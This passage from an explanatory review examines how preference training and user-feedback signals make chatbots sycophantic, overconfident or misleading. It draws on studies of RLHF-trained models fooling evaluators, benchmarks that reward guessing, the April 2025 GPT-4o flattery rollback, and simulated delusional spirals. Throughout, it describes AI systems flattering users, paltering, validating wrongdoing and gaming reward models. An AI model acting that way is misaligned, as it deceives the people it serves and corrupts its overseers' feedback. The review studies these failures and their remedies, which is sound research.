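Companies also hire freelancers, limit their time and learn from public votes. But they train much larger models, and some collect new comparisons as the model changes, as Bai and colleagues did. Raters can then penalise a new trick if they notice it.

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll report a more serious difference, which they found in the experiment's code. During RLHF, the reward models scored reading answers without the passage, so they could judge only how plausible an argument sounded. The policy saw little of the passage either, because the software cut it off after about 480 tokens. GPT-4o estimated that 86 to 88% of the shortened passages didn't contain enough information to settle the question. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the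 model chose the same letter for about 98% of questions. A policy trained this way can learn to argue better for a guess but not to find the right answer.

They then gave both the policy and the reward model the full passage, switched to Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before it answered. Accuracy now rose from 49% to 72% during training (an appendix gives 36% to 70%). When they removed the passage but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. So the missing passage accounts for most of the failure to improve, and the change of model or the reasoning step also made some difference.

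Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluation, and they retrained only the version that used Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, they found that the software had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The limit alone could have encouraged dense code, but they didn't test this.

Wen and colleagues told them that the limited information was part of the design, because human evaluation has similar limits in practice. This partly justifies limiting what the reward model sees. Reading 5,000 tokens takes about a quarter of an hour, so a rater with three minutes can't read them all, but can still search for a quotation. The argument is a weak defence of cutting the policy's text, since a company has every reason to show its chatbot the document that a user is asking about.

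The experiment is therefore weak evidence of how much ordinary commercial training makes models mislead people. But it shows that when neither the policy nor the reward model can determine the correct answer, training for approval can produce wrong answers that people accept more often, even when they have the source. A commercial chatbot is in a similar position whenever someone asks a question that neither it nor the rater can answer.

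### Calibration

A chatbot that doesn't know the answer could at least say how unsure it is. A weather forecaster is *calibrated* if it rains on 70% of the days they give a 70% chance of rain. Likewise, a language model is calibrated if 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct.

Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions. It is 90% confident about 60 of them and gets 42 right, which is 70%. It is 60% confident about the other 40 and gets 24 right, which is 60%. The second group is perfectly calibrated, while the first is overconfident by 20 points. Researchers often summarise such gaps with the *expected calibration error*:

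ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · | accuracy_b − confidence_b |

Here N is the number of questions and n_b is the number in group b. In the example, the ECE is 0.6 × 20 + 0.4 × 0, or 12 percentage points. A model can have a low ECE without being accurate. For example, a model that guesses at true-or-false questions and always reports 50% confidence is calibrated, but its answers are useless.

*Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) gives an example from American medical licensing questions. When GPT-4 gave its chosen answers an average probability of 96%, it was right 93% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right only 55% of the time at a similar probability.

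Next-token prediction encourages calibration, but the RLHF objective does not. If a question's first option is right 70% of the time in the training text, the average loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the model gives that option a probability of 70%. At 97%, the loss would be 1.07. Now suppose the reward model scores the first option 0.5 higher than the alternative and β is 0.2. The exact solution from earlier sections then raises that option's probability from 70% to 97%, although it is still right only 70% of the time.

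### What preference training does to confidence

OpenAI reported in its GPT-4 technical report (2023) that the base model's probabilities matched its accuracy well on multiple-choice questions, and that the match was worse after reinforcement learning. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints the plots. This result alone doesn't show that GPT-4 expressed too much confidence to users, because a model's probabilities can differ from the confidence it expresses in words.

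In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) had models answer common-sense questions and rate their own confidence from 0 to 10. Models trained only with supervised fine-tuning used a fairly wide range of ratings, while versions trained further with PPO or DPO mostly rated themselves near the top of the scale.

To find out why, the researchers made two copies of each reply and added a random confidence rating to each copy, from 7 to 10 on one and from 0 to 3 on the other. The reward models consistently preferred the copy with the higher rating, even when the reply was bad. Preference datasets seldom contain numerical ratings like these, so raters can't have taught this preference directly. The reward models may have generalized from a broader preference for confident language, like the one Hosking and colleagues found in people.

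Leng and colleagues tried two remedies. One trains the reward model further, so that it prefers high confidence on replies that raters chose and low confidence on replies they rejected. The other leaves the reward model alone and changes the score during PPO:

r = r̂ + 2 · ( r̂ − average ) · ( s − 0.5 )

Here r̂ is the score the reply gets when its confidence rating is removed, the average is a running average of recent scores, and s is that rating on a scale from 0 to 1. If the average is 0.5, a reply that scores 1 with a confidence of 0.9 gets 1.4. A reply that scores 0 gets −0.4 with the same confidence, but 0.4 with a confidence of 0.1.

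Ordinary PPO generally made the models more accurate but worse calibrated. Both remedies improved calibration with little or no loss of accuracy. On school maths problems, the first reduced Llama 3 8B's expected calibration error by 6.44 points compared with ordinary PPO. But both use the reward model's scores as a substitute for knowing whether an answer is true. If the reward model gives a convincing falsehood a high score, the policy learns to state that falsehood with confidence.

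Measurements from 2025 disagree about whether preference training harms calibration in general:

- *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three stages of one model, Mistral 7B. The base version and the one with supervised fine-tuning were better calibrated than the one trained further with DPO, which was significantly miscalibrated.
- *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) measured an ECE of 21.2% for GPT-4o, and 25.2% for a Llama 3.1 8B trained with supervised fine-tuning and DPO. Corrections based on a base model's confidence reduced these to 7.0% and 5.4%.
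- *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found the opposite pattern in Qwen3. At every size tested, the models with later training were better calibrated than their base versions, and their confidence was a better guide to which answers were right.

Only the first of these separates preference training from supervised fine-tuning, and it covers a single model from 2023. Qwen3 shows that training after the base stage doesn't have to damage calibration. The success of the corrections suggests that overconfident models often have better information about their own uncertainty than their answers reveal, or at least that a related base model does.

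### Tests that reward guessing

Kalai and colleagues, most of whom work at OpenAI, explain confident errors without blaming raters. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave three different wrong dates.

Some false answers originate in the base model. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model can't work out one it hasn't seen. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear exactly once, a calibrated base model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This estimate uses a method associated with Alan Turing, in which the share of things seen only once indicates how much remains unseen. Later training could in principle teach the model to say "I don't know" in these cases, and Kalai and colleagues ask why it so often doesn't.

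Kalai and colleagues blame the tests that companies use to compare models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with probability p of being right scores p points on average if it answers and zero if it abstains. Even a random guess at a birthday is worth 1/365 of a point on average, so guessing is always a better strategy than abstaining. Of the ten prominent benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, could give some, but under its instructions "I don't know" might score below a fair answer containing invented facts.

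Their remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in each question and deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) · t/(1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. For a model that is 60% sure, the choice depends on the penalty:

| Threshold t | Penalty for a wrong answer | Expected score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
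| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | "I don't know" |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | "I don't know" |

(The paper gives the penalty at 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.)

In this account, the scoring rule rewards guessing even when graders make no mistakes, so changing the rule might help but hiring better raters wouldn't. If the problem is instead that raters prefer confident answers, they will keep rewarding bluffs however benchmarks are scored. Both explanations can be true, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists them as separate causes.

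They can also reinforce each other. Suppose the penalty is 3 and the grader accepts 70% of wrong answers, as Wen and colleagues' evaluators did after the model was trained on Chatbot Arena votes. A wrong answer then gains one point 70% of the time and loses three points 30% of the time, for an average of −0.2. If the grader always accepts correct answers, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining whenever the model's confidence is above about 17%, far below the intended 75%.

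Kalai and colleagues prove what the tests reward, but they don't measure how much this affects finished models. The effect depends on how much developers train or select models for high test scores. It could be quite direct in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where developers often use the same right-or-wrong scoring during training. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that RLHF and similar methods have reduced some falsehoods, including conspiracy theories and common misconceptions. Later training should help with errors like the Great Wall myth, but errors about obscure birthdays are much harder to fix.

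### Indifference to truth

A reply can also mislead without containing a false statement. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) borrows a term from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who used "bullshit" for statements made without regard to whether they are true. The paper introduces a numerical Bullshit Index for this indifference and sorts replies into four kinds:

- **Empty rhetoric** sounds good and says little.
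- **Paltering** uses true statements to create a false impression. An invented example is "The Great Wall is thousands of miles long, and astronauts can see city lights from orbit."
- **Weasel words** are vague enough to avoid commitment.
- **Unverified claims** have no support.

The tests included BullshitEval, a new set of 2,400 scenarios involving 100 AI assistants, and existing data on shopping and political neutrality. The paper reports that RLHF significantly increased bullshit. Prompting models to reason step by step increased empty rhetoric and paltering in particular. On political subjects, weasel words were the most common kind of bullshit.

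These results add to the work on calibration because paltering misleads with true statements, so a rater who checks every fact will find nothing wrong. But indifference to truth is hard to measure, because researchers have to compare a model's claims with its beliefs, which they can only estimate. If they base the estimate on the model's probabilities, preference training may have changed those too. Applying the four categories also takes judgement. "May help some people" is evasive in an advertisement but fair in a summary of a weak medical trial. A developer who penalised every vague phrase could end up with a model that sounds more certain than it should.

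### Helping raters check

If raters reward errors because they miss them, developers can try to make the errors easier to find. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained OpenAI models to write critiques of code. On code with naturally occurring mistakes, people preferred the model's critique to a human one 63% of the time. The critics also caught more bugs than contractors paid to review code, and found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked "flawless", even though most of those tasks didn't involve code.

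Critics sometimes report bugs that don't exist, which could persuade a rater to reject good code. Contractors working with a critic caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. The count of bugs found is better evidence than the 63% figure, because the critics were trained with RLHF and a persuasive critique can win a comparison without being accurate.

Tools help raters only as far as raters use them. The programming evaluators in Wen and colleagues' study could run the code, but they still accepted 47.9% of the wrong programs from the RLHF-trained model because their few simple tests missed the errors. A critic that suggested unusual inputs might have helped. Wen and colleagues point out that most research on assisting raters hasn't tested that assistance against subtle, misleading errors like these.

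Evidence has similar limits. Sparrow's raters had web passages to read but still accepted more replies than DeepMind's own checks found true. Chandna and colleagues, in their corrected version of the reading experiment, gave the reward model the story and marked which quotations matched it exactly. This makes invented quotations easy to penalise, but a real quotation can still be irrelevant or misleading out of context.

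### Where automatic checks work

For some tasks, developers can base the reward on correctness instead of a rater's judgement. In a control experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded models for choosing the right answer or passing all of a problem's tests. Accuracy rose on both tasks, and evaluators' acceptance of wrong answers increased much less than it had under the original rewards.

However, the check covered only part of each reading reply. The model was right more often, but nothing rewarded its argument, so its explanations remained unconvincing and evaluators often said they were unsure. A developer who wants correct answers that people can understand would have to reward the explanation separately, and would probably need a person or another model to judge it.

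An incomplete automatic check can cause the same trouble as a hurried rater. The original programming reward ran only the two easiest tests, and the policy learned to write programs that passed simple tests and failed harder ones. Running all of the tests worked better because people without a time limit had written them with difficult cases in mind. Nobody can write such tests for advice about a job offer or a marriage. A program could check that a line for a talk doesn't claim the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, but it couldn't tell whether the line would still mislead the audience.

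## What happens when users' approval becomes the measure?

When no automatic test can check a chatbot's advice, a company with hundreds of millions of users can watch how they react. OpenAI collects thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT's users and runs *A/B tests*, which give two groups of users different versions of a product and compare what the groups do. These measures are cheap, but users are judging replies to their own messages, and Shapira and colleagues expected the preference for agreement to be strongest in that situation. In April 2025, an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, did well in A/B tests but was so flattering that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

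### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In its first, short account of the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. A longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes how the company updates its models. Engineers test many small changes separately, then combine them. During reinforcement learning, the company uses several reward signals for whether replies are correct, helpful, safe, in line with the Model Spec and popular with users.

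The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial by itself. One of them added thumbs-up and thumbs-down data as an extra reward signal. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI hasn't said how much weight each signal had, but an invented example shows why the weights matter. Suppose the primary signal scores Reply B, which corrects the Great Wall myth, 0.5 higher than Reply A, which repeats it, while the thumbs signal scores A higher by 1. If the primary signal gets 60% of the weight and the thumbs signal 40%, A's combined score is higher by 0.4 × 1 − 0.6 × 0.5, or 0.1. With β at 0.1 and a starting model that writes each reply half the time, the ideal policy writes A less than 1% of the time under the primary signal alone, but 73% of the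 time under the combined score.

The thumbs signal is only one possible cause of the sycophancy. OpenAI said memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. It called its explanation an early assessment, and neither account reports retraining the model without the thumbs signal to see whether the sycophancy went away.

Before release, OpenAI tested the model on fixed sets of questions, ran safety checks, had experts try it out and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test. The results on the fixed tests were generally good, and the users seemed to like the model, but some expert testers said it felt slightly off. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the model, giving the users' approval more weight than the testers' unease, and later described this as the wrong call.

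Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation. According to four of them, users preferred the winning version in the A/B test, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI didn't mention this result in its own accounts. In the longer one, it said only that A/B tests look at feedback, side-by-side preferences and "usage patterns". But it confirmed to the newspaper that it pays attention to whether people return, and Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said that in early 2023 it had started tracking how often people used the product.

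The accounts also differ on how clear the warnings were. OpenAI said that no one had explicitly flagged sycophancy in its hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Employees told the newspaper that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found HH too eager to validate users and keep them talking. They said the team had also set up a chat channel to discuss the model's sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became part of the formal review, but the employees' version makes the release harder to excuse.

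OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. Users soon complained about unearned praise. When one of them mockingly proposed a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". By Sunday, OpenAI had decided to withdraw the update. It changed the system prompt that night to reduce the flattery. On Monday it started a full rollback, which took about a day.

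The rollback returned users to GG, a version from late March. OpenAI described GG as more balanced, but it still had the problem. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had complained that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI didn't go back further because it didn't want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding.

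OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B results looked good. It also said it would give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models before launch and announce even subtle updates. In its first account, it had promised to give heavy weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That should help when users grow tired of flattery or discover that a reply was wrong, but it won't help much when they stay satisfied because they never learn of an error, such as a claim that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon.

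### What return visits measure

People may come back to a chatbot because its last answer solved their problem, or because they enjoyed hearing that they were right. If success is measured by daily users, both visits count equally. OpenAI already had some evidence that heavy use could be a bad sign. In late 2024, its researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the people who used ChatGPT the most had, on average, the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't show that ChatGPT harmed them, since people who are already lonely or unwell may turn to it more often.

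In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less validating GPT-5 as the default. Some users complained that the new model was cold and that they had lost a friend. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* notes that people in a Reddit question-and-answer session also said they missed GPT-4o's friendliness. So users had objected to both the flattering model and the cooler one, though they weren't necessarily the same users. An A/B test that averages everyone's reactions can hide this kind of split. After the April incident, OpenAI had acknowledged that no single default could suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week.

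By October, Turley had declared a "Code Orange" because of competitive pressure. According to four employees, he told staff that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of increasing daily users 5% by the end of the year. That month, OpenAI also let customers choose a personality such as "candid" or "friendly". The choice helps people who dislike flattery, but those who most want a chatbot to take their side can choose a warmer personality.

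OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement", but a target for daily users can't tell the company how much of their use is healthy.

### How often chatbots take the user's side

A thumbs-up shows that a user liked a reply, but not whether the reply was too flattering. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) introduced ELEPHANT, a benchmark that measures social sycophancy. It counts replies that express approval and replies that avoid unwelcome advice or criticism, since both protect what the sociologist Erving Goffman called *face*, the favourable self-image that people try to keep up in company.

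The researchers compared eight models' replies to 3,027 requests for advice with replies written by people:

| Behaviour | Models | People |
|---|---|---|
| Reassures the user without any criticism | 76% | 22% |
| Hedges or phrases advice indirectly | 87% | 20% |
| Accepts the assumptions in the request | 90% | 60% |
| Suggests only coping or reflection, not changing the situation | 53% | 17% |

These gaps partly reflect differences in manners. The human replies came from professional advice columnists and from popular Reddit comments, where bluntness can win votes. The researchers don't treat these replies as the right answers. The results also depend on how researchers define sycophancy. Gemini 1.5 Flash was the least sycophantic model on ELEPHANT but the most sycophantic in another group's test of agreement with factual claims.

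In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (*Science*, 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues looked more narrowly at whether replies approved of something the user had done or planned to do. They tested 11 models, including GPT-4o and GPT-5, and reported that these approved of users' actions "49% more often than humans". The comparison is easy to misread, because the average gap on general requests for advice was 48 percentage points, with people approving 39% of the time and the models about 87%. The Decoder gives the range as 38 to 55 points above the human figure.

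The percentages leave out replies that took no clear side, because human checkers couldn't classify those reliably. For the median model, only 885 of the 3,027 replies remained. The 87% figure therefore describes how chatbots judge people in the replies that take a clear side, not in all replies. The researchers found the same pattern when they counted the vaguer replies in other ways.

The models also took the writer's side in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts in which the community had decided that the writer was in the wrong. When they took a side on statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, they approved 47% of the time.

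### What validation does to people

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a dispute and read a single reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. All the disputes came from Reddit posts where the community had judged the writer to be in the wrong but GPT-4o had sided with the writer. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight rounds.

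The table gives the effect of approval compared with disapproval, in points on a scale from 1 to 7:

| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were right | Willingness to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, reply warm or machine-like | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

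Repairing the conflict meant apologising, doing something to improve the situation or changing one's own behaviour. Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute, and 75% of those who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

Participants rated the approving replies 9 to 15% higher for quality and generally trusted their source more. In the live chats and the first experiment, they also said they were 13% more likely to use the chatbot again for similar questions. They trusted replies less when they believed an AI had written them, but neither an AI label nor a warmer tone changed how much the replies affected their judgement.

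The comparison is starker than most real choices between replies. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in their preprint that they told one version of the live chatbot to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. Neither version weighed the case, so a user who really had been in the right would have got better advice from the validating version. The imagined disputes are therefore better evidence that validation misleads people, because an independent group had judged the person in them to be at fault.

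The study also had no neutral chatbot. The researchers had considered one, but people often took neutral replies as approval. Without one, we can't tell how much of the difference came from praise making people more certain and how much from criticism making them less certain. The ratings have the same limitation. People preferred approval to condemnation, but they might like a tactful reply that finds fault on both sides just as much. They also only said they would come back, which is weaker evidence than the return visits OpenAI records.

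The result is still relevant to companies that train chatbots on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the live chats, the approving version scored 0.46 points higher for quality on the seven-point scale. Training can turn even a modest difference in reward into a large change in behaviour.

### When flattery puts people off

An earlier experiment found that sycophancy reduced trust. Carro (2024), in *Flattering to Deceive*, gave 100 people three factual questions, such as the month in which Napoleon died. Half used ordinary ChatGPT and half used a version designed to agree with whatever answer they suggested. Everyone had to consult the chatbot on the first question, but doing so was optional for the other two. Of the 50 people with ordinary ChatGPT, 47 consulted it and followed its answer on all three questions, compared with 29 of the 50 with the sycophantic version.

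Carro acknowledges that the chatbot's agreement was highly exaggerated. She also excluded 70 other participants, some because the chatbot had given them accurate answers instead of sycophantic ones. The remaining participants had therefore seen a particularly blatant form of sycophancy. She concluded that sycophancy reduced trust even among those who never learned the correct answers, but in that group the fall in self-reported trust was not statistically significant.

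Sixteen people in that group followed the sycophantic chatbot on every question, and 15 of them said afterwards that its answers weren't reliable or accurate. A company that measured only use would have counted all of them as satisfied.

Carro's participants wanted a fact and could tell that the chatbot was echoing them. In a personal dispute, there may be no fact to look up, and people can mistake agreement for a fair assessment. Many of Cheng and colleagues' participants described the approving chatbot as "objective" or "honest". Style may matter too. In an experiment with 224 people, Sun and Wang's *Be Friendly, Not Friends* (2025) found that agreement raised trust when the chatbot's tone was neutral, but lowered it when the chatbot also paid compliments, because it then seemed less authentic. The April version of GPT-4o was easy to mock because its flattery was obvious. Subtler agreement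 would probably have drawn fewer complaints and might have stayed in the product longer.

### Memory and the consumer apps

Most sycophancy tests start with an empty conversation, but chatbots increasingly keep notes on their users and draw on past chats. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) used two weeks of real conversations from 38 people to test whether this context made a model too approving and whether the model started to reflect the user's point of view.

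Context tended to make the models more approving. In the preprint, Jain and Park (2025) report the largest increases from memory profiles, including 45% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some models became more agreeable even when the added context was synthetic and unrelated to the user, so a long prompt alone may sometimes have this effect. The models reflected a user's viewpoint more only when they could infer it accurately from the conversations. In MIT EECS's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable*, Shomik Jain warns that people who outsource their thinking to a chatbot over a long period may end up in an echo chamber. Penn State, where some of the researchers work, lists giving users more control over how a model uses what it knows about them as one possible remedy.

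The effect seems to vary. In *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, Kelley and Riedl (2026) tested nine models on advice, moral judgements and debates. Personalisation brought the models emotionally closer to users, but its effect on whether the models kept an independent view depended on their role. This fits OpenAI's observation that memory had worsened sycophancy in some cases but not, as far as it could tell, in general.

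A model's sycophancy can also depend on whether people use it through its app. Researchers usually test models through an *application programming interface* (API), which lets a developer's software send requests without the system prompt and other features of the consumer app. In *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, Klem and Peters (2026) gave four recent models the same Reddit disputes through the app and the API, then scored the replies with an adapted version of ELEPHANT. Across all its measures, ChatGPT was sycophantic 82% of the time in the app and 64% through the API. Claude and Gemini were also more sycophantic in their apps, by 18 and 10 percentage points, while DeepSeek was 8 points less sycophantic in its app.

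DeepSeek's reversal is much larger than its overall figure suggests. It told both people in a dispute that they had done nothing wrong 82% of the time through the API, compared with 43% in its app.

Klem and Peters couldn't identify what caused these differences. Instructions to be warm may explain them, but companies don't disclose everything their apps add. An earlier comparison by Kirgis and colleagues, which Klem and Peters cite, found that GPT-4o gave more open praise through the API than in ChatGPT, with almost no difference for GPT-5. A sycophancy score measured through an API may therefore not match what the public gets, and it may often be too low.

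### How agreement can build into delusion

Some people have come out of long chatbot conversations convinced that they had made a historic mathematical discovery or were living in a simulation. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises while talking to ChatGPT. In November 2025, OpenAI was facing five wrongful-death lawsuits. The claims are allegations, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported no court ruling on any of them. We also can't tell from collections of cases how many of these people would have become ill without a chatbot.

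Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, asked whether agreement alone could produce such a spiral, even in someone who reasons perfectly. They simulated a user who is unsure which of two claims is true. Each round of the conversation goes like this:

1. The user voices one of the claims. The more they believe a claim, the more likely they are to voice it.
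2. The chatbot draws two pieces of evidence. Each has a 60% chance of supporting the truth and a 40% chance of supporting the falsehood.
3. The chatbot reports one piece. An impartial chatbot chooses at random. A sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the claim that the user has just voiced, and makes it up if necessary.
4. The user updates their belief by the rules of probability, on the assumption that the chatbot is impartial.

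Each report multiplies the odds of the claim it supports by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. A user who starts at even odds becomes 99% sure of the falsehood after hearing 12 more reports for it than against it. The researchers counted that level of certainty in the falsehood as a catastrophic spiral. They ran 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy.

Spirals almost never happened with an impartial chatbot, but they were significantly more common when the chatbot was sycophantic in just 10% of rounds. When it was always sycophantic, half of users ended up believing the falsehood, because the chatbot confirmed whichever claim they happened to voice first. A chatbot that made up random evidence also misled users, but less often, because its errors didn't follow their opinions.

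Forbidding the chatbot to lie reduced the number of spirals but didn't prevent them. Suppose a truthful chatbot always picks the evidence that the user would like best. When the user voices the falsehood, the chatbot can support it unless both pieces of evidence favour the truth, so it succeeds 1 − 0.6², or 64%, of the time. When the user voices the truth, the chatbot reports evidence for the falsehood only if it has nothing else, which happens 0.4², or 16%, of the time. If the user's confidence in the falsehood is q, the chance that the next report supports it is

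0.64q + 0.16(1 − q)

This is more than one half once q is above about 71%. Three more misleading reports than accurate ones are enough to take a user past that point. After that, the chatbot's true statements tend to push them further from the truth. For example, it might keep telling someone drawn to the Great Wall myth how long the Wall is.

The researchers then simulated a user who knows that the chatbot may be sycophantic and tries to work out how often. Spirals became much rarer, but when the chatbot was sycophantic in 10 to 50% of rounds, they were still more common than with an impartial chatbot. Above 50%, the user noticed the pattern and stopped trusting what the chatbot reported.

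Chandra and colleagues regard their ideal reasoner as an upper limit on how well people could resist a spiral, but the limit applies only to people who, like the simulated user, get all their evidence from the chatbot. Someone who also talks to friends or reads a newspaper has other chances to recover. The simulation shows how a spiral can happen, but the researchers chose plausible settings rather than fitting them to data, so it can't be used to estimate how common spirals are. The results also suggest that making chatbots more accurate may not fix the problem. When the simulated user knew about sycophancy, the truthful chatbot caused more spirals than the one that made things up, probably because selective evidence is harder to detect than invented evidence.

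## Which changes to the feedback help, and what do they cost?

Chandra and colleagues' simulated user was safer after learning to distrust the chatbot. Developers can instead try to prevent sycophancy by changing the training examples, the reward, the judge, when responses are judged, or the model's internal activity. They can also choose not to release a model that fails a test. Most of these remedies reduce sycophancy on the tests their inventors chose, but there is much less evidence that they do so on other tests. A chatbot that agrees less can also become colder or needlessly contrary.

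### Examples in which the user's opinion is irrelevant

Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, changed the training examples. They turned the labels in 17 public collections of labelled text into true and false claims. If "this movie is great" is labelled positive, for example, a true claim is that the sentence expresses positive sentiment, and a false claim is that it doesn't. Each prompt introduced an invented professor of linguistics who agreed or disagreed with the claim, then asked the model for its own view. The correct answer depended only on whether the claim was true. A similar set about the Great Wall would include users who believe the myth and users who doubt it, with the same answer for both.

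The researchers first asked each model about the claims without any user opinion, and removed the ones it got wrong. If a model can't tell whether a claim is true, the training examples show it only that the right answer sometimes matches the user's opinion and sometimes doesn't, so it may learn to answer at random. Even the largest of Google's Flan-PaLM models, with 540 billion weights, needed only about six hours of training on 512 chips.

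One test used false sums such as "1 + 1 = 956446". Before the extra training, nearly all the models rejected these sums when the user gave no opinion, but tended to accept them when the user said they were correct. Afterwards, the larger models rejected almost all of them in both cases. The smallest model, with 8 billion weights, accepted every one, possibly because it had only been guessing which claims were true.

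On questions of opinion, the models repeated the user's view 4.7 to 10% less often, averaged over three tests. *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (Papadatos and Freedman, 2024) points out that the gain came from only one test, a survey about language-processing research. Results on the politics and philosophy tests didn't improve. The survey's subject is close to that of the training prompts, so the models may have learned to ignore opinions mainly in that setting. The results on the sums show some transfer to a new subject, but the sums used the same agree-or-disagree format as the training prompts.

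### A penalty in the reward

Papadatos and Freedman changed the reward instead. They trained a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads a reward model's internal activity, to tell sycophantic replies from others. It gives each reply a score s, positive for sycophantic replies and negative for the rest, and the new reward is

r_new(x, y) = r(x, y) − λ · s(x, y)

They chose λ so that the penalty typically varied three-quarters as much as the original reward. In the Great Wall example, Reply A had a reward of 1.2 and Reply B had 0.2. If the probe scores them 1 and −1 and λ is 0.75, Reply A's reward drops to 0.45 and Reply B's rises to 0.95, so the correction now has the higher reward.

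The test used best-of-N with up to 32 comments on each of 300 poems. The researchers measured how often a model's comment became more positive when the user said they liked the poem, and subtracted how often it became more positive when the user said they disliked it. As N increased, this gap grew with the original reward and shrank with the penalty.

A model that was equally harsh about every poem would also have a small gap, so the result doesn't show that the comments became fairer. The probe also doesn't measure whether the user is right. Shapira and colleagues' proposed penalty avoids this problem by applying only to false beliefs, whereas Fein and colleagues' correction also reduced agreement with users who were right. Poems have no correct answer, so Papadatos and Freedman's experiment couldn't reveal the same fault.

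Papadatos and Freedman didn't test the penalty in reinforcement learning, where the policy could learn to flatter in ways the probe doesn't detect. They note that other researchers have found probes to be brittle.

Rubrics make a reward easier to inspect because each criterion is written down. They can still bring back a bias toward longer replies, which have more chances to satisfy a criterion. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for its flagship model, corrects for this on HealthBench, a test that scores health answers with rubrics. On the professional version, OpenAI deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, so its score falls from 68.2 to 64.7. On the ordinary version, the older GPT-5.5 leads Astra 58.4 to 56.9 before the correction but trails 56.5 to 58.3 after it. These are test scores, but using an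 uncorrected rubric as a training reward would encourage the model to write more.

### Written principles and AI judges

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022) replaced some of the human raters with a model that follows written principles. The training goes like this:

1. A model trained to be helpful answers prompts that invite harmful replies.
2. The model criticises each answer in the light of a principle and rewrites it. Developers fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers.
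3. The fine-tuned model writes pairs of replies, and a model picks the one in each pair that fits a principle better.
4. These choices train a reward model, together with people's comparisons for helpfulness. Reinforcement learning then proceeds as in ordinary RLHF.

Anthropic needed no human labels for harmfulness. It could also change the objective by editing a principle and having the model judge the replies again, which is much quicker than collecting new human comparisons. Bai and colleagues' earlier assistant evaded difficult requests, and Anthropic also wanted the new model to explain its objections instead.

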